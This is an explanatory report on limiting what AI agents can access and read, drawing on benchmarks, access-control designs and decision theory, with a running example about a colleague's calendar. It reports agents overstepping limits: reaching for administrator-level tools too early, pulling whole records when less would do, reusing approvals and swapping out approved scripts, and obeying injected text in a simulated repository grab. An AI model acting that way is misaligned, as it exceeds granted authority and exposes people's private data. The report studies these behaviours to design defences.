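Claude Sonnet 4.5 took unnecessary data in 48.2% of cases in one test, whereas its successor, Sonnet 4.6, was the most restrained model in another, ToolPrivBench. The difference could come from the newer version's training, or a model that avoids administrator tools may still request whole records from ordinary ones. Neither version appears in both tests, so the results can't show which explanation is right. Still, a good ToolPrivBench score isn't enough to show that an agent will limit the data it reads.

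Some evidence from real use suggests that agents choose convenient methods that expose more than the task requires, though it concerns publishing data rather than reading it. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports that over 13,000 internal images were published openly on GitHub. *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026) attributes this to coding agents using public workarounds to share screenshots.

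### Privilege labels and instructions

An agent might choose better if it could see how much authority each tool has. Parkinson and colleagues tested this by adding a short label to every tool description in ToolPrivBench. The label for a narrow tool that changes an employee's manager might be "write, cost 3/10", and the label for one that edits the company database directly might be "administer, cost 8/10". In a second version, they instead instructed the agent to follow least privilege, and in a third they did both. As a control, they added labels in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time.

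In the table, "early" means the agent used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones, and "any" means it used a broad tool at any point.

| Model | Early, no help | Early, labels | Early, instruction | Early, both | Any, no help | Any, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 70.4% | 63.4% |
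| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

The privilege labels lowered early use by up to 19.3 percentage points. Response-time labels produced no real reduction for any model and raised early use by 12.1 points for DeepSeek-v3.2, so the benefit came from the information about privilege, not the extra text. The instruction alone lowered early use at least as much as the privilege labels did for every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

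Labels affected how soon the agents used a broad tool much more often than whether they used one. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one narrow tool and then used a broad one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools once and then used the same broad one. With labels and the instruction together, it retried the first narrow tool and succeeded. Across all the scenarios, this model completed 18.8% of tasks without any broad tool when it had neither, 21.5% with labels alone, and 51.1% with both.

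The instruction tells agents to retry a failed tool or try others at the same privilege level. This test favors it because that strategy succeeds in ToolPrivBench. It may help less when the narrow tool can't do the job. Yang and colleagues, who wrote the instruction, found that its effect on small models weakened as failures accumulated. In PrivacyPeek, where the problem is excess data, an instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 48.2% to 36.5% and GPT-5.1's from 20.6% to 11.8%. The rate stayed above half its original level for every model tested.

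An operator could apply the same idea to information by labeling each tool or field with how much it reveals, though none of these experiments tried that. Whoever writes the labels would need to be trustworthy. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, two small models still improved nearly as much overall, which also means that a model may follow a wrong label.

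### Training agents to use less

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably teach agents to choose the narrower of two acceptable tools. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's early use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Small models were then trained specifically to prefer narrow tools. They first learned from about 2,000 example runs, then practiced on new scenarios for a reward. A run earned 1 point if the agent finished with narrow tools alone, 0.3 if it used a broad tool after trying every narrow one, and −1 if it used a broad tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of using broad tools too early fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool choice changed little, and the largest drop was about 3 points.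 The training scenarios were different from the test scenarios but had the same form, including narrow tools that failed once and then worked.

Tu and Tu (2026) used more varied training in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks in a working terminal and a set of connected services. Each task had its own limits on six kinds of authority, including access to secrets and the breadth of an action. The model lost reward only for exceeding those limits, so it could use more authority when a task required it. For example, an agent asked only to suggest a repair needs to read the bug report, and editing a file would be excessive, but an agent asked to copy information into a database has to write to it.

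On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5% after training. The trained model made no forbidden reads, while the original model attempted 52. These results come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.6% and the other two about 86%.

Almost none of this carried over to ToolPrivBench.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Early use of broad tools, ordinary prompt | Early use, least-privilege instruction |
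|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| After 1,500 tasks | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| After 400 further tasks | 38.1% | 26.7% |

Without the instruction, the first round of training made no measurable difference. The rate fell clearly only after training on 400 further tasks, half of which imitated ToolPrivBench's style, with temporary failures and tempting shortcuts. Tu and Tu suggest that the model had learned restraint but needed a prompt to apply it to unfamiliar tools. A simpler explanation is that it had learned what to do in the situations it practiced, and those didn't emphasize recovering from a failed tool enough.

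Yang and colleagues' larger improvement fits the same explanation, since their training closely resembled the test, although the two studies started from different models. An operator with unusual calendar or file tools should therefore expect smaller gains from such training than those published, unless the training includes similar tools. Tu and Tu recommend keeping even a trained agent behind permission checks and inside an isolated environment.

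## Rules for granting information beyond the declaration

An operator can withdraw a permission at any time but can't take back information the agent has already received. Once a tool result enters the agent's context, the agent can use it at every later step, even if the operator removes the tool a second later. Many agents also save notes to a memory that later sessions load, so the information can outlast the conversation.

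Let P(t) stand for the permissions an agent holds at step t. The operator can make P(t) smaller than P(t−1), but what the agent may know depends on every permission it has held so far:

possible knowledge at step t = everything readable under any of P(1), P(2), …, P(t)

The set of information an agent has read can only grow until someone discards its context and any saved notes. Any decision to grant a request for more must therefore be right before the agent reads the data. An expiry time prevents future reads but doesn't undo earlier ones. The agent also makes its request after it has started reading, when injected text may already have misled it.

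Suppose the assistant arranging a meeting with Dana has declared that it needs the start and end times of her Thursday entries. The user turns out to be free only from 1:00 to 2:00, when Dana is busy. The meeting could still happen if Dana can move her 1:00 entry, so the assistant asks for that entry's title, which is "Budget review". Letting the assistant read all of Thursday's titles would also reveal her cardiology appointment.

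### No extension

The simplest rule is to refuse every request for information beyond the declaration. pledge works this way, letting a program narrow its list of permitted operations but never widen it. Under this rule, the assistant reports that it found no common hour, and the user can write to Dana. Nothing the assistant reads can expand what it may read next, and nobody has to judge its requests.

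Refusing all access beyond the declaration can leave tasks unfinished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that controls which files and commands a coding agent can use. In one test, many tasks needed something outside the agent's initial list. With extensions to that list turned off, agents finished 21% of the runs, compared with 97% when they had unrestricted access.

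If a declaration cannot be extended, whoever writes it also has a reason to include anything the task might conceivably need. The user could instead start a new task with a longer declaration, but that amounts to a human approving an extension.

### Extensions listed in advance

The full version of PORTICO lets the agent choose an extension from a list but not add to the list:

1. Before the task starts, the operator supplies a contract. It lists the initial files and commands, the extensions the agent may request, the events that end each extension, and what is always forbidden.
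2. The agent requests an extension. Software checks the request against the contract and the current phase of the task, and ignores the agent's reasons for asking.
3. If the contract allows the extension, the software issues a handle, a reference that works only for a particular file and kind of access.
4. The software cancels the handle when a listed event occurs, such as the tests passing. It must observe the event itself, so an agent can't prolong or renew access by describing its progress.

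In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and may request access to a second. It can never open the packaging notes, because no rule in the contract covers them.

For Dana's calendar, the operator could list one extension that releases the title of any entry that overlaps the user's only free hour. The software would check both calendars, release "Budget review" and withhold the title of the 2:30 entry. But the operator has to anticipate this situation. If the useful information were in an email, the assistant would not get it.

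The rules also need to test whether the agent has a reason to ask. In the timeout example, the agent can get the second file by requesting it during any of three broad phases. An agent that habitually asks for more than it needs could collect every extension on such a list, so the list would give it the same information as a longer declaration, only slightly later.

The model Qwen3-Coder 30B attempted 37 tasks five times each. Allowing extensions raised the share of finished runs from 21% to 87%. Agents stayed within the contract in every PORTICO run, compared with 92% of the unrestricted runs. This tests the software more than the contracts, because the same contract determined both what PORTICO allowed and how Santos-Grueiro scored the run. If a contract wrongly allows a file, PORTICO allows it too.

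Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of ending access by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same extensions but never cancelled them. After the subtask ended, agents tried to read the extra file again. PORTICO blocked the read in all 10 runs, and the other version allowed it in all 10. In a separate check, PORTICO blocked all six attempts to write through an old handle, and the other version blocked none.

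Across 42 combinations of models and tasks from real software projects, agents finished 31 with PORTICO, which ends extensions, and all 42 when extensions never ended. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no way to renew it, and some models didn't request it again.

Cancelling an agent's read access is less effective than cancelling its write access, which prevents any further changes. The contents of a file the agent has already read stay in its context, and Santos-Grueiro notes that cancelling read access does not change "model memory". The assistant could no longer read a title that Dana adds tomorrow, but it would still know about the budget review. An operator should therefore make each extension as narrow as possible rather than rely on ending it quickly.

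### Human approval

A person can judge a request that nobody anticipated. The Model Context Protocol divides access into scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read", and includes a procedure for adding them in steps. Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that receives a request beyond the current scopes should refuse it and name the scopes the request needs. The application running the agent then asks for a new access token, usually with the user's approval, and tries again.

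Because the server names the missing scope, the agent doesn't have to work out what to ask for. Each new request should include the scopes the application requested earlier as well as the missing ones, so the scopes accumulate. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes an application that replaced its old scopes instead. It gained permission to write employee records but lost permission to read them, then regained read permission and lost write permission, in an endless loop. Combining the scopes fixes the loop, but an assistant that needed titles for one meeting may still have access to them for the next.

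The protocol's scopes can also be much broader than the request. Security guidance for the Model Context Protocol recommends that servers ask for related scopes together to reduce prompts, though it warns against bundling unrelated ones. Dana's calendar service might therefore ask for access to all event details when the assistant needs only one title. WorkOS points out that a scope the user granted three hours ago can still authorize an agent to delete a database, and that the protocol gives the server no standard way to demand a new confirmation.

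Approval also protects people only if they read the requests. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier is for the coding agent Claude Code and comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 97%.

An experiment gives better evidence of how carefully people read such prompts. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

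Anthropic was making the case for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But low stakes alone don't easily explain why they got worse as the session went on. Frequent requests for more information would probably make users less attentive in the same way.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may often have done so because the plan was poor rather than unsafe. Still, people seem to engage more with a plan than with a stream of small prompts. This favors having users review the declaration at the start and keeping later requests rare.

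The automated reviewer's design is useful for judging extensions. The reviewer is a separate model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't argue for its request, and injected text in a result doesn't reach the reviewer directly. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

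However, in the version Anthropic described in March 2026, tools that only read or search files skipped this review because they can't change anything. An interface that limits information has to review those read and search requests. Anthropic has since added rules about where the agent may access and share secrets and confidential information.

In March, the reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent.

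### Approval for one exact request

An approval should cover one exact request and work once. Otherwise, an agent with approval to read "the title" could read a different entry's title or reuse the approval next week. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested both restrictions in a system that checks an agent's commands before they run.

Jing's first version tied each approval to a description of the action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and then run it. In the improved version, software computes a short code from the file's exact bytes at approval and again just before the file runs. If the two codes differ, the script doesn't run. In tests of changes made after approval, this raised the share of attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. When seven such attacks were actually run, two deleted a decoy file before the improvement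 and none did afterward.

An early version also blocked only 77.8% of agents' attempts to reuse approvals. Making each approval single-use raised this to 100%. The component that runs the command records that the approval has been used, so a failure elsewhere can't make it valid again.

Jing built both the system and the tests and ran them on one computer. The study did not measure how well people decide what to approve. Someone who clicks through every prompt will approve a harmful command even if the prompt states it exactly.

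The person approving a request to read information normally sees the question but not the answer. A user who approves "the title of Dana's one o'clock entry" doesn't know whether the title is private. In a minimum information interface, a separate component has already computed the answer, so it could show Dana "Budget review" before releasing it. Her refusal would then depend on the contents and could itself reveal something about them. A single-use approval would stop the assistant from asking the same question again under that approval after Dana puts something else in that hour.

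### Prices and time limits

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes charging an agent for extra permissions, with a person involved only when the agent can't afford a request. Nobody has tested the proposal, and its worked example is a simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea. It has three limits:

| Limit | Meaning | Possible setting for Dana's calendar |
|---|---|---|
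| Baseline | What the agent always holds at no cost | Start and end times |
| Envelope | The most it can obtain unless the owner changes the policy | Titles of this week's entries |
| Ceiling | Combinations that no session may contain | Untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things |

Permissions above the baseline expire after a set time. While the agent holds them, they use up a budget that slowly refills. The price depends on how powerful the permission is and how close the session is to a forbidden combination. If p is the share of the combination that the session would contain with the new permission, the software multiplies the price by:

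1/(1 − p)

With one of the three properties in the table, p is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, the multiplier is 3. The software refuses the third property regardless of the remaining budget. Repeated requests, including refused ones, also increase the amount deducted from the budget, but this increase fades with time.

The agent sees the prices and can give up a permission early to save money. When the budget runs out, the agent loses everything above the baseline.

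Dana's titles are sensitive, and other people may have written some of them, so permission to read them gives the assistant two of the three properties. If reading uses 1 unit a minute before the multiplier, it uses 3 after it. The assistant could read "Budget review", return the permission after a minute and suggest that the user ask Dana to move the review. If the operator counts invitations as a way to send data out, the assistant could not send Dana one itself, and a person would have to send it or approve an exception.

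Charging by the minute suits write access, because a misled agent can do more damage the longer it holds the permission. It suits read access less well. The charge for access to the titles is 3 units for one minute and 180 for an hour, but the assistant can read them all in the first minute. An operator who wants to limit information could instead charge for each answer, because the bits revealed add up across answers.

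In the simulation, an injected instruction leads a coding agent to request access to one private code repository a minute. The total price climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute as the agent gains access to eight repositories. The budget doesn't cover a ninth, so the owner receives a single combined request for 22 more. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight, but by then it could have read every file in them. The ceiling stops it from publishing the code. According to the proposal, the budget limits exposure, not harm, and a disclosure can take seconds.

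The idea of charging for access to information is older than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on access to secrets. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on a screen for a day. Fuzzy multi-level security (2007) added a middle range between permission and refusal, where access was available at a price, and a 2008 design let employees buy tokens in a market. Later systems gave users periodic budgets for exceptional access. Budget-aware role-based access control (2012–13) also charged more for powerful roles.

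The designers of these systems worried that constant price decisions would burden people and that users would spend leftover budget just before it expired. Agents don't tire of comparing prices, but the threat of an audit doesn't deter them, so software has to enforce the budget. It is unknown whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices. In the ToolPrivBench experiments, showing agents the cost of each tool made them slower to use broad tools but often didn't stop them. A misled agent can also use prices to identify sensitive data.

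### Restrictions that outlast a permission

The elastic proposal does account for what an agent remembers. Its labels for untrusted text and sensitive data stay attached to a session after the permissions that let in that text or data expire. The assistant therefore can't read Dana's titles, wait for the permission to expire and then post them somewhere. In the simulation, the agent tries to publish code about 15 minutes after losing access to the private repositories, and the software still blocks it.

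These lasting labels record that a session once had access to sensitive data, but not whether the agent's next message contains any. So they can block legitimate work, such as moving code from a private repository to a public one, unless the owner approves an exception.

The restriction ends when the operator discards the session's context. The operator also has to discard saved memory and temporary copies, because a note such as "Dana has a cardiology appointment at 2:30" would carry the information into a session with no restrictions. Only the owner can start a new session, so the agent can't clear its record by asking for one, and any sub-agents it creates inherit the labels. The labels can't stay attached to data that the agent has already passed to someone outside the system.

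Discarding everything also loses useful results. If the assistant has established that Dana can move her one o'clock entry, the next session needs that fact but not the entry's title. The system therefore needs a way to choose which facts to keep.

### Evidence and saved results

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Purpose IR*, distinguish the information needed to compute a result from the information allowed to persist. In their example, a user asks, "Do I have a meeting reminder?" The sender, time, place, phone number and message text can all help answer the question, but the user asked only for a yes or no. Agents often copy the other details into plans, summaries and memories, where later steps can read them. Purpose IR limits what gets saved:

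1. A small language model reads the user's task, but none of the data, and proposes which facts and outputs the task needs.
2. Ordinary software turns the proposal into a fixed program and rejects invalid ones.
3. The program extracts values of specified types, such as a yes or no, a count or a single field. Its later steps can use those values but can't reopen the source.
4. The software builds the saved record from the declared outputs alone.

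If two sets of data produce the same values for the declared outputs, the saved records contain the same facts. Suppose the task is to check whether Dana's one o'clock entry is an internal meeting. The saved answer is "yes" whether the title is "Budget review" or "Team lunch", so nobody can recover the title from it. This guarantee depends on the program matching what the user wanted. If the small model misreads the task, the software will enforce the wrong limit.

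Chen and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 cases in three systems for building agents. They measured how often the saved record was free of unauthorized information, how often it still contained what the task needed, and how often both were true.

| Method | No unauthorized information | Needed result kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 80.5% | 23.9% |
| A version of FIDES | 99.1% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
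| Purpose IR | 99.6% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Purpose IR without its final step | 34.9% | 71.2% | 24.2% |

The last row shows why building a new record from the declared outputs matters. Without that step, the software had the right answers but also saved much of the evidence behind them.

The advantage was smaller on PrivacyLens, an existing benchmark that measures what agents do instead of what they save. Purpose IR's actions were both private and helpful in 77.3% of the 493 cases, compared with 66.9% for the next best method. FIDES scored higher on privacy than Purpose IR, 95.9% to 86.6%, but was much less helpful.

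Tasks with several connected parts were harder to translate. In a separate set of 300, the small model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, led to a correct program in 194 cases. A model with 27 billion parameters did so in 288, so some of the errors come from the small model's size.

Purpose IR limits what is kept after a step, but not what the agent sees during it. An agent that reads the full meeting reminder could obey an instruction hidden in it, or send the phone number to someone, before the software builds the saved record. An operator could prevent this by extracting the values before the agent reads anything. The agent would then receive only the answer about Dana's one o'clock entry, with no title to remove from its context afterward.

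## What is lost when the agent sees less

If an assistant learns only that Dana's one o'clock entry is an internal meeting, it can't use anything else in the entry. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof relevant to this loss, showing that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideal decision maker's choice. Pettigrew (2024) says in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931.

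### Good's theorem

Suppose the user and Dana have no free hour in common on Thursday. The assistant can ask Dana to move her one o'clock entry, or it can arrange to meet next week. It estimates a 40% chance that the entry can be moved, and the user values the outcomes as follows.

| Choice | Entry can move (40%) | Entry can't move (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Dana to move it | 10 | 0 | 4 |
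| Meet next week | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without more information, the assistant chooses next week, which is worth 5. Now suppose the entry's title would settle whether it can move. The assistant would ask Dana to move it in the 40% of cases where that works, and choose next week in the rest:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7

Seeing the title is therefore worth 2 units on average. The same reasoning works for any set of choices. A reader who has the information can pick the best option for each answer instead of one option for all answers, so the average result can't be lower than that of any single option.

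*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) defines one signal as less informative than another if someone who has the second could produce the first from it without knowing anything else about the situation. This definition fits filters well, since anyone with Dana's full entries could produce a list of her busy times from them alone. An ideal reader with the full entries does at least as well as one with the list, because it could always make the list and ignore the rest.

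The proof assumes that the information is true, that exactly one of the possible answers applies, and that the reader updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. In an example from Pettigrew, a person thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so the person would stay in. After learning that it isn't raining, they go out, because the average is now 10. If it turns out to be windy, the true information has left them 2 units worse off.

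Good's theorem applies only when revealing the information has no downside, so it doesn't imply that an operator should reveal everything. A tool that shows all of Thursday's titles also exposes Dana's cardiology appointment, and the operator has to weigh that against the 2 units. Under the theorem, information that couldn't change any choice has no value. A declaration would therefore lose nothing if it covered everything relevant to the agent's choices, but it is hard to know what that includes.

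### When more information makes the outcome worse

The theorem can fail if the reader is unreliable. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions. Someone who glances at it can only narrow the position down to three neighboring ones. They can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is an odd number, or buy the same bet on even numbers. Before looking, neither bet is worth buying, because each has a 50% chance of winning. But if the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the person bets on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so they would do better not to look. The example only works if the person can't tell exactly what the glance has taught them, because otherwise they would realize that the middle position is the right one.

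Ahmed and Salow also cite John Geanakoplos, who found that the theorem fails for readers who forget things or take signals at face value. That is closer to the problem with language models. An agent that obeys an instruction planted in a meeting title has taken a signal at face value, and it would have chosen better without the title. Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant that shares a person's goals may do best to withhold information if the person makes more mistakes when given all of it. In their model the human makes the mistakes, but the reasoning also applies to an agent distracted by irrelevant text.

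The theorem also measures the value of information by the goals of whoever receives it. An agent with an aim its operator would reject could use extra information, such as the time of the next log review, to pursue that aim more effectively. Emmons and colleagues proved a version of Good's result for an assistant and a human who share goals and act optimally. The pair can always get the best possible result without the assistant's overall strategy hiding anything from the human. They note that when players have competing interests, giving everyone the same knowledge can make them all worse off.

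Other people may also react to what the agent knows. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example in which you must take one of two boxes and can first look out of the window to see whether it's raining. Someone who predicts your behavior reliably has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, or $2 in the white box if she didn't. You think each prediction is equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you become confident that she expected it and take the black box, which by your earlier estimate is worth only 50 cents. This assumes a decision theory that counts only what a choice causes. In a more everyday case, a hotel knows that an assistant has seen its user's budget and holds out for the full amount.

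Information can also spoil the thing it is about. Schwarz's example is a crime novel you no longer want to read once you know who the villain is. Similarly, a coding test loses its value if the agent has seen the expected answers.

### The minimum a task requires

The essay *Entanglement* argues that an AI needs a lot of information about its environment to solve any important task. It says this matters partly for testing, because a convincing test would have to supply all that information. By the same argument, an interface that withholds the information would keep the AI from solving the task.

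The main example is an AI that helps someone play chess. A walking robot playing the game would see the room and everyone in it. A fixed camera would reveal less, and a black-and-white camera less still. The player could instead type in the opponent's moves, so that the AI learns nothing about the room. Resetting the AI after every turn would leave it with only the current position. The player could also disguise which of several mirror-image positions is the real one. But the AI has to know something about the board to recommend a move.

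How much information an agent needs depends on how good the result has to be. In another of the essay's examples, an AI adds up the expenses for a project. An exact total requires exact amounts. If an error of $1,000 is acceptable, the user could round each amount to the nearest $100. Rounding changes each amount by at most $50, so the total stays within the acceptable error for up to 20 items. The essay suggests that as the agent gets less information, it does gradually worse at some tasks, such as recommending places to visit on vacation, and abruptly fails at others, such as preparing a tax return.

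*Entanglement* also rules out some apparent ways around the minimum. The player could ask the AI for a program that plays chess and then give the position only to the program. The AI would learn nothing about the game, but the program would receive all the information the AI would have needed. The booking service for Dana's calendar likewise shifts information from the AI to another system.

All this is conjecture, with no proof and no agreed way to measure the minimum. It is convincing for chess partly because everyone already knows what kind of information matters.

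### Debugging and research

Debugging is different because no one knows which file the agent needs until after a search. If a fault could be in any of 1,000 files, naming the right one takes about 10 bits, but an agent may have to read dozens of files to find it. An operator could have a separate component do the search and show the agent only the right file, but that component would then be doing much of the debugging.

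*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well software can predict what a coding agent will need. For each of 184 tasks, a search tool read a description of the problem and ranked the functions most likely to need changes. Its first ten guesses were correct in about 42% of cases. The agent's own answers were correct in about 39%, and combining the two raised this to about 54%. An interface that released only the tool's ten guesses would therefore often have withheld code that the agent had to change.

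In other experiments, Yang and colleagues gave agents up to 1,000 lines of code selected in advance, while still letting them read everything else. The Qwen models used 18–34% fewer commands for reading and searching, but the researchers could not establish that they fixed more bugs. Agents that were not given this code never opened 80% of it. Models that have to state their needs beforehand do no better, since those tested in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* often left out permissions that the task required.

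For research tasks, comparing search engines gives a rough idea of how much an agent's accuracy falls when it misses relevant documents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, had agents answer difficult questions from a fixed collection of documents. With an older keyword search, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found 47% of the relevant documents and answered 48.2% of the questions correctly. With a search engine trained for agents, it found 88% of the documents and answered 76.2% correctly. Both times, the agent kept only its latest five search results in view. A filter that poorly predicts what the agent needs could reduce accuracy as much as the weaker search engine did.

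Restrictions can also have drawbacks when the agent can identify the information it needs. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench lowered scores on solvable tasks, and SWE-Pruner's filter made one model take more steps to answer questions about code.

### Coding agents under security policies

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what ordinary company security rules cost 12 coding agents. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a terminal, and ran every agent three times on each task under each of three policies:

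- With no restrictions, the agent had administrator rights, full internet access and permission to write anywhere.
- Under the middle policy, it lost only its administrator rights.
- Under the strictest policy, it could also reach only 205 approved web domains and write only to its workspace and a few other folders.

Even the strictest policy let agents read files anywhere, so the results measure the effects of limiting writing, internet access and administrator rights much more than the effects of limiting what an agent sees. Only the internet restriction directly withheld information. In the table, cost is the average for one pass through all 89 tasks.

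| Model | Solved, no restrictions | Solved, no administrator rights | Solved, strictest policy | Cost, no restrictions | Cost, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | $24.60 | $30.27 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | $316.44 | $375.30 |
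| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215.26 | $290.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | $123.44 | $164.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | $30.12 | $39.40 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $24.93 | $36.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | $19.34 | $26.26 |
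| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | $19.82 | $26.63 |

Every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more under the strictest policy, but the relative size of the two effects varied. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, while its cost rose by 167%. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points, while its cost rose by only 16%. Removing administrator rights lowered the average success rate across the 12 agents from about 74% to 61%, and adding limits on internet access and writing lowered it only slightly further, to 59%.

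The models ran in different agent software, so the table doesn't compare the models alone. Without restrictions, Luna solved 71.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex but 34.5% in xAI's Grok Build.

Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy, mostly because they required the agent to write to a protected folder. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up early, but they ran out of time more often (16.4% of runs, up from 12.0%) and submitted more wrong solutions (15.5%, up from 12.8%). Davidovich and colleagues also ran Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strictest policy. The typical cost roughly tripled on both, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling tools it could no longer install. Success stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

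Nobody told the agents what the policy blocked, so they had to discover each limit from an error. A list of restrictions, like the list of removed fields that OpenPort returns, might have saved some of that effort.

The losses were fairly predictable from whether a task's published solution still worked under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, agents' success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. An operator could test a declaration by checking whether known solutions to typical tasks still work with only the declared access.

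### Removing old observations

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested removing old tool results from an agent's context while it fixed software bugs. The software kept the latest ten results and all of the agent's own reasoning, and replaced earlier results with a short placeholder.

| Model | Solved with all results | Solved with old results removed | Change in cost |
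|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | −50.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | −9.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | −52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | −56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | −57.1% |

Only the loss in the last row was statistically significant. Yang and colleagues found similarly small changes, of −0.5 and +2.0 percentage points, when they removed all but the latest ten results for two newer models. Whether this saved money depended on the price of repeated text. Many providers charge a tenth of the normal price or less for text that matches the start of an earlier request. Replacing an old result breaks the match, so the developer pays full price for everything after it. For Qwen3.6-27B, removing old results cut costs by 19% without such a discount but raised them by 116% when repeated text cost a tenth as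 much. The agent also went back for about two removed items per run.

Removing old results often helped search agents. Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of 11.7 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of middling ability, when it used a good search engine. An ideal reader would never do better with less information, so the result suggests that old pages were distracting the model. Stronger models gained less and sometimes lost. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.1 points on one benchmark and lost 4.8 on another. The 0.1-point gain understates how many answers changed, because removing old results fixed about as many as it broke.

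These experiments support clearing an agent's context more than withholding data from it. The agent had read each result before it was cleared, could keep the important parts in its reasoning, and could usually fetch the result again. An agent behind a minimum information interface can do none of this with data it never receives.

### Missed warnings

An agent that sees less also has fewer chances to notice a problem. Suppose the notes on Dana's cardiology appointment say that she will be sedated and must go straight home. An assistant that sees only start and end times would book her for four o'clock. An agent that pays invoices may receive only an amount and an account number, and miss that the email changing the account came from a misspelled address. An assistant that receives only "yes" can't tell that the calendar stopped updating on Monday. In each of these hypothetical cases, the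 warning is in a field that the task doesn't normally need, so a careful declaration would probably leave it out.

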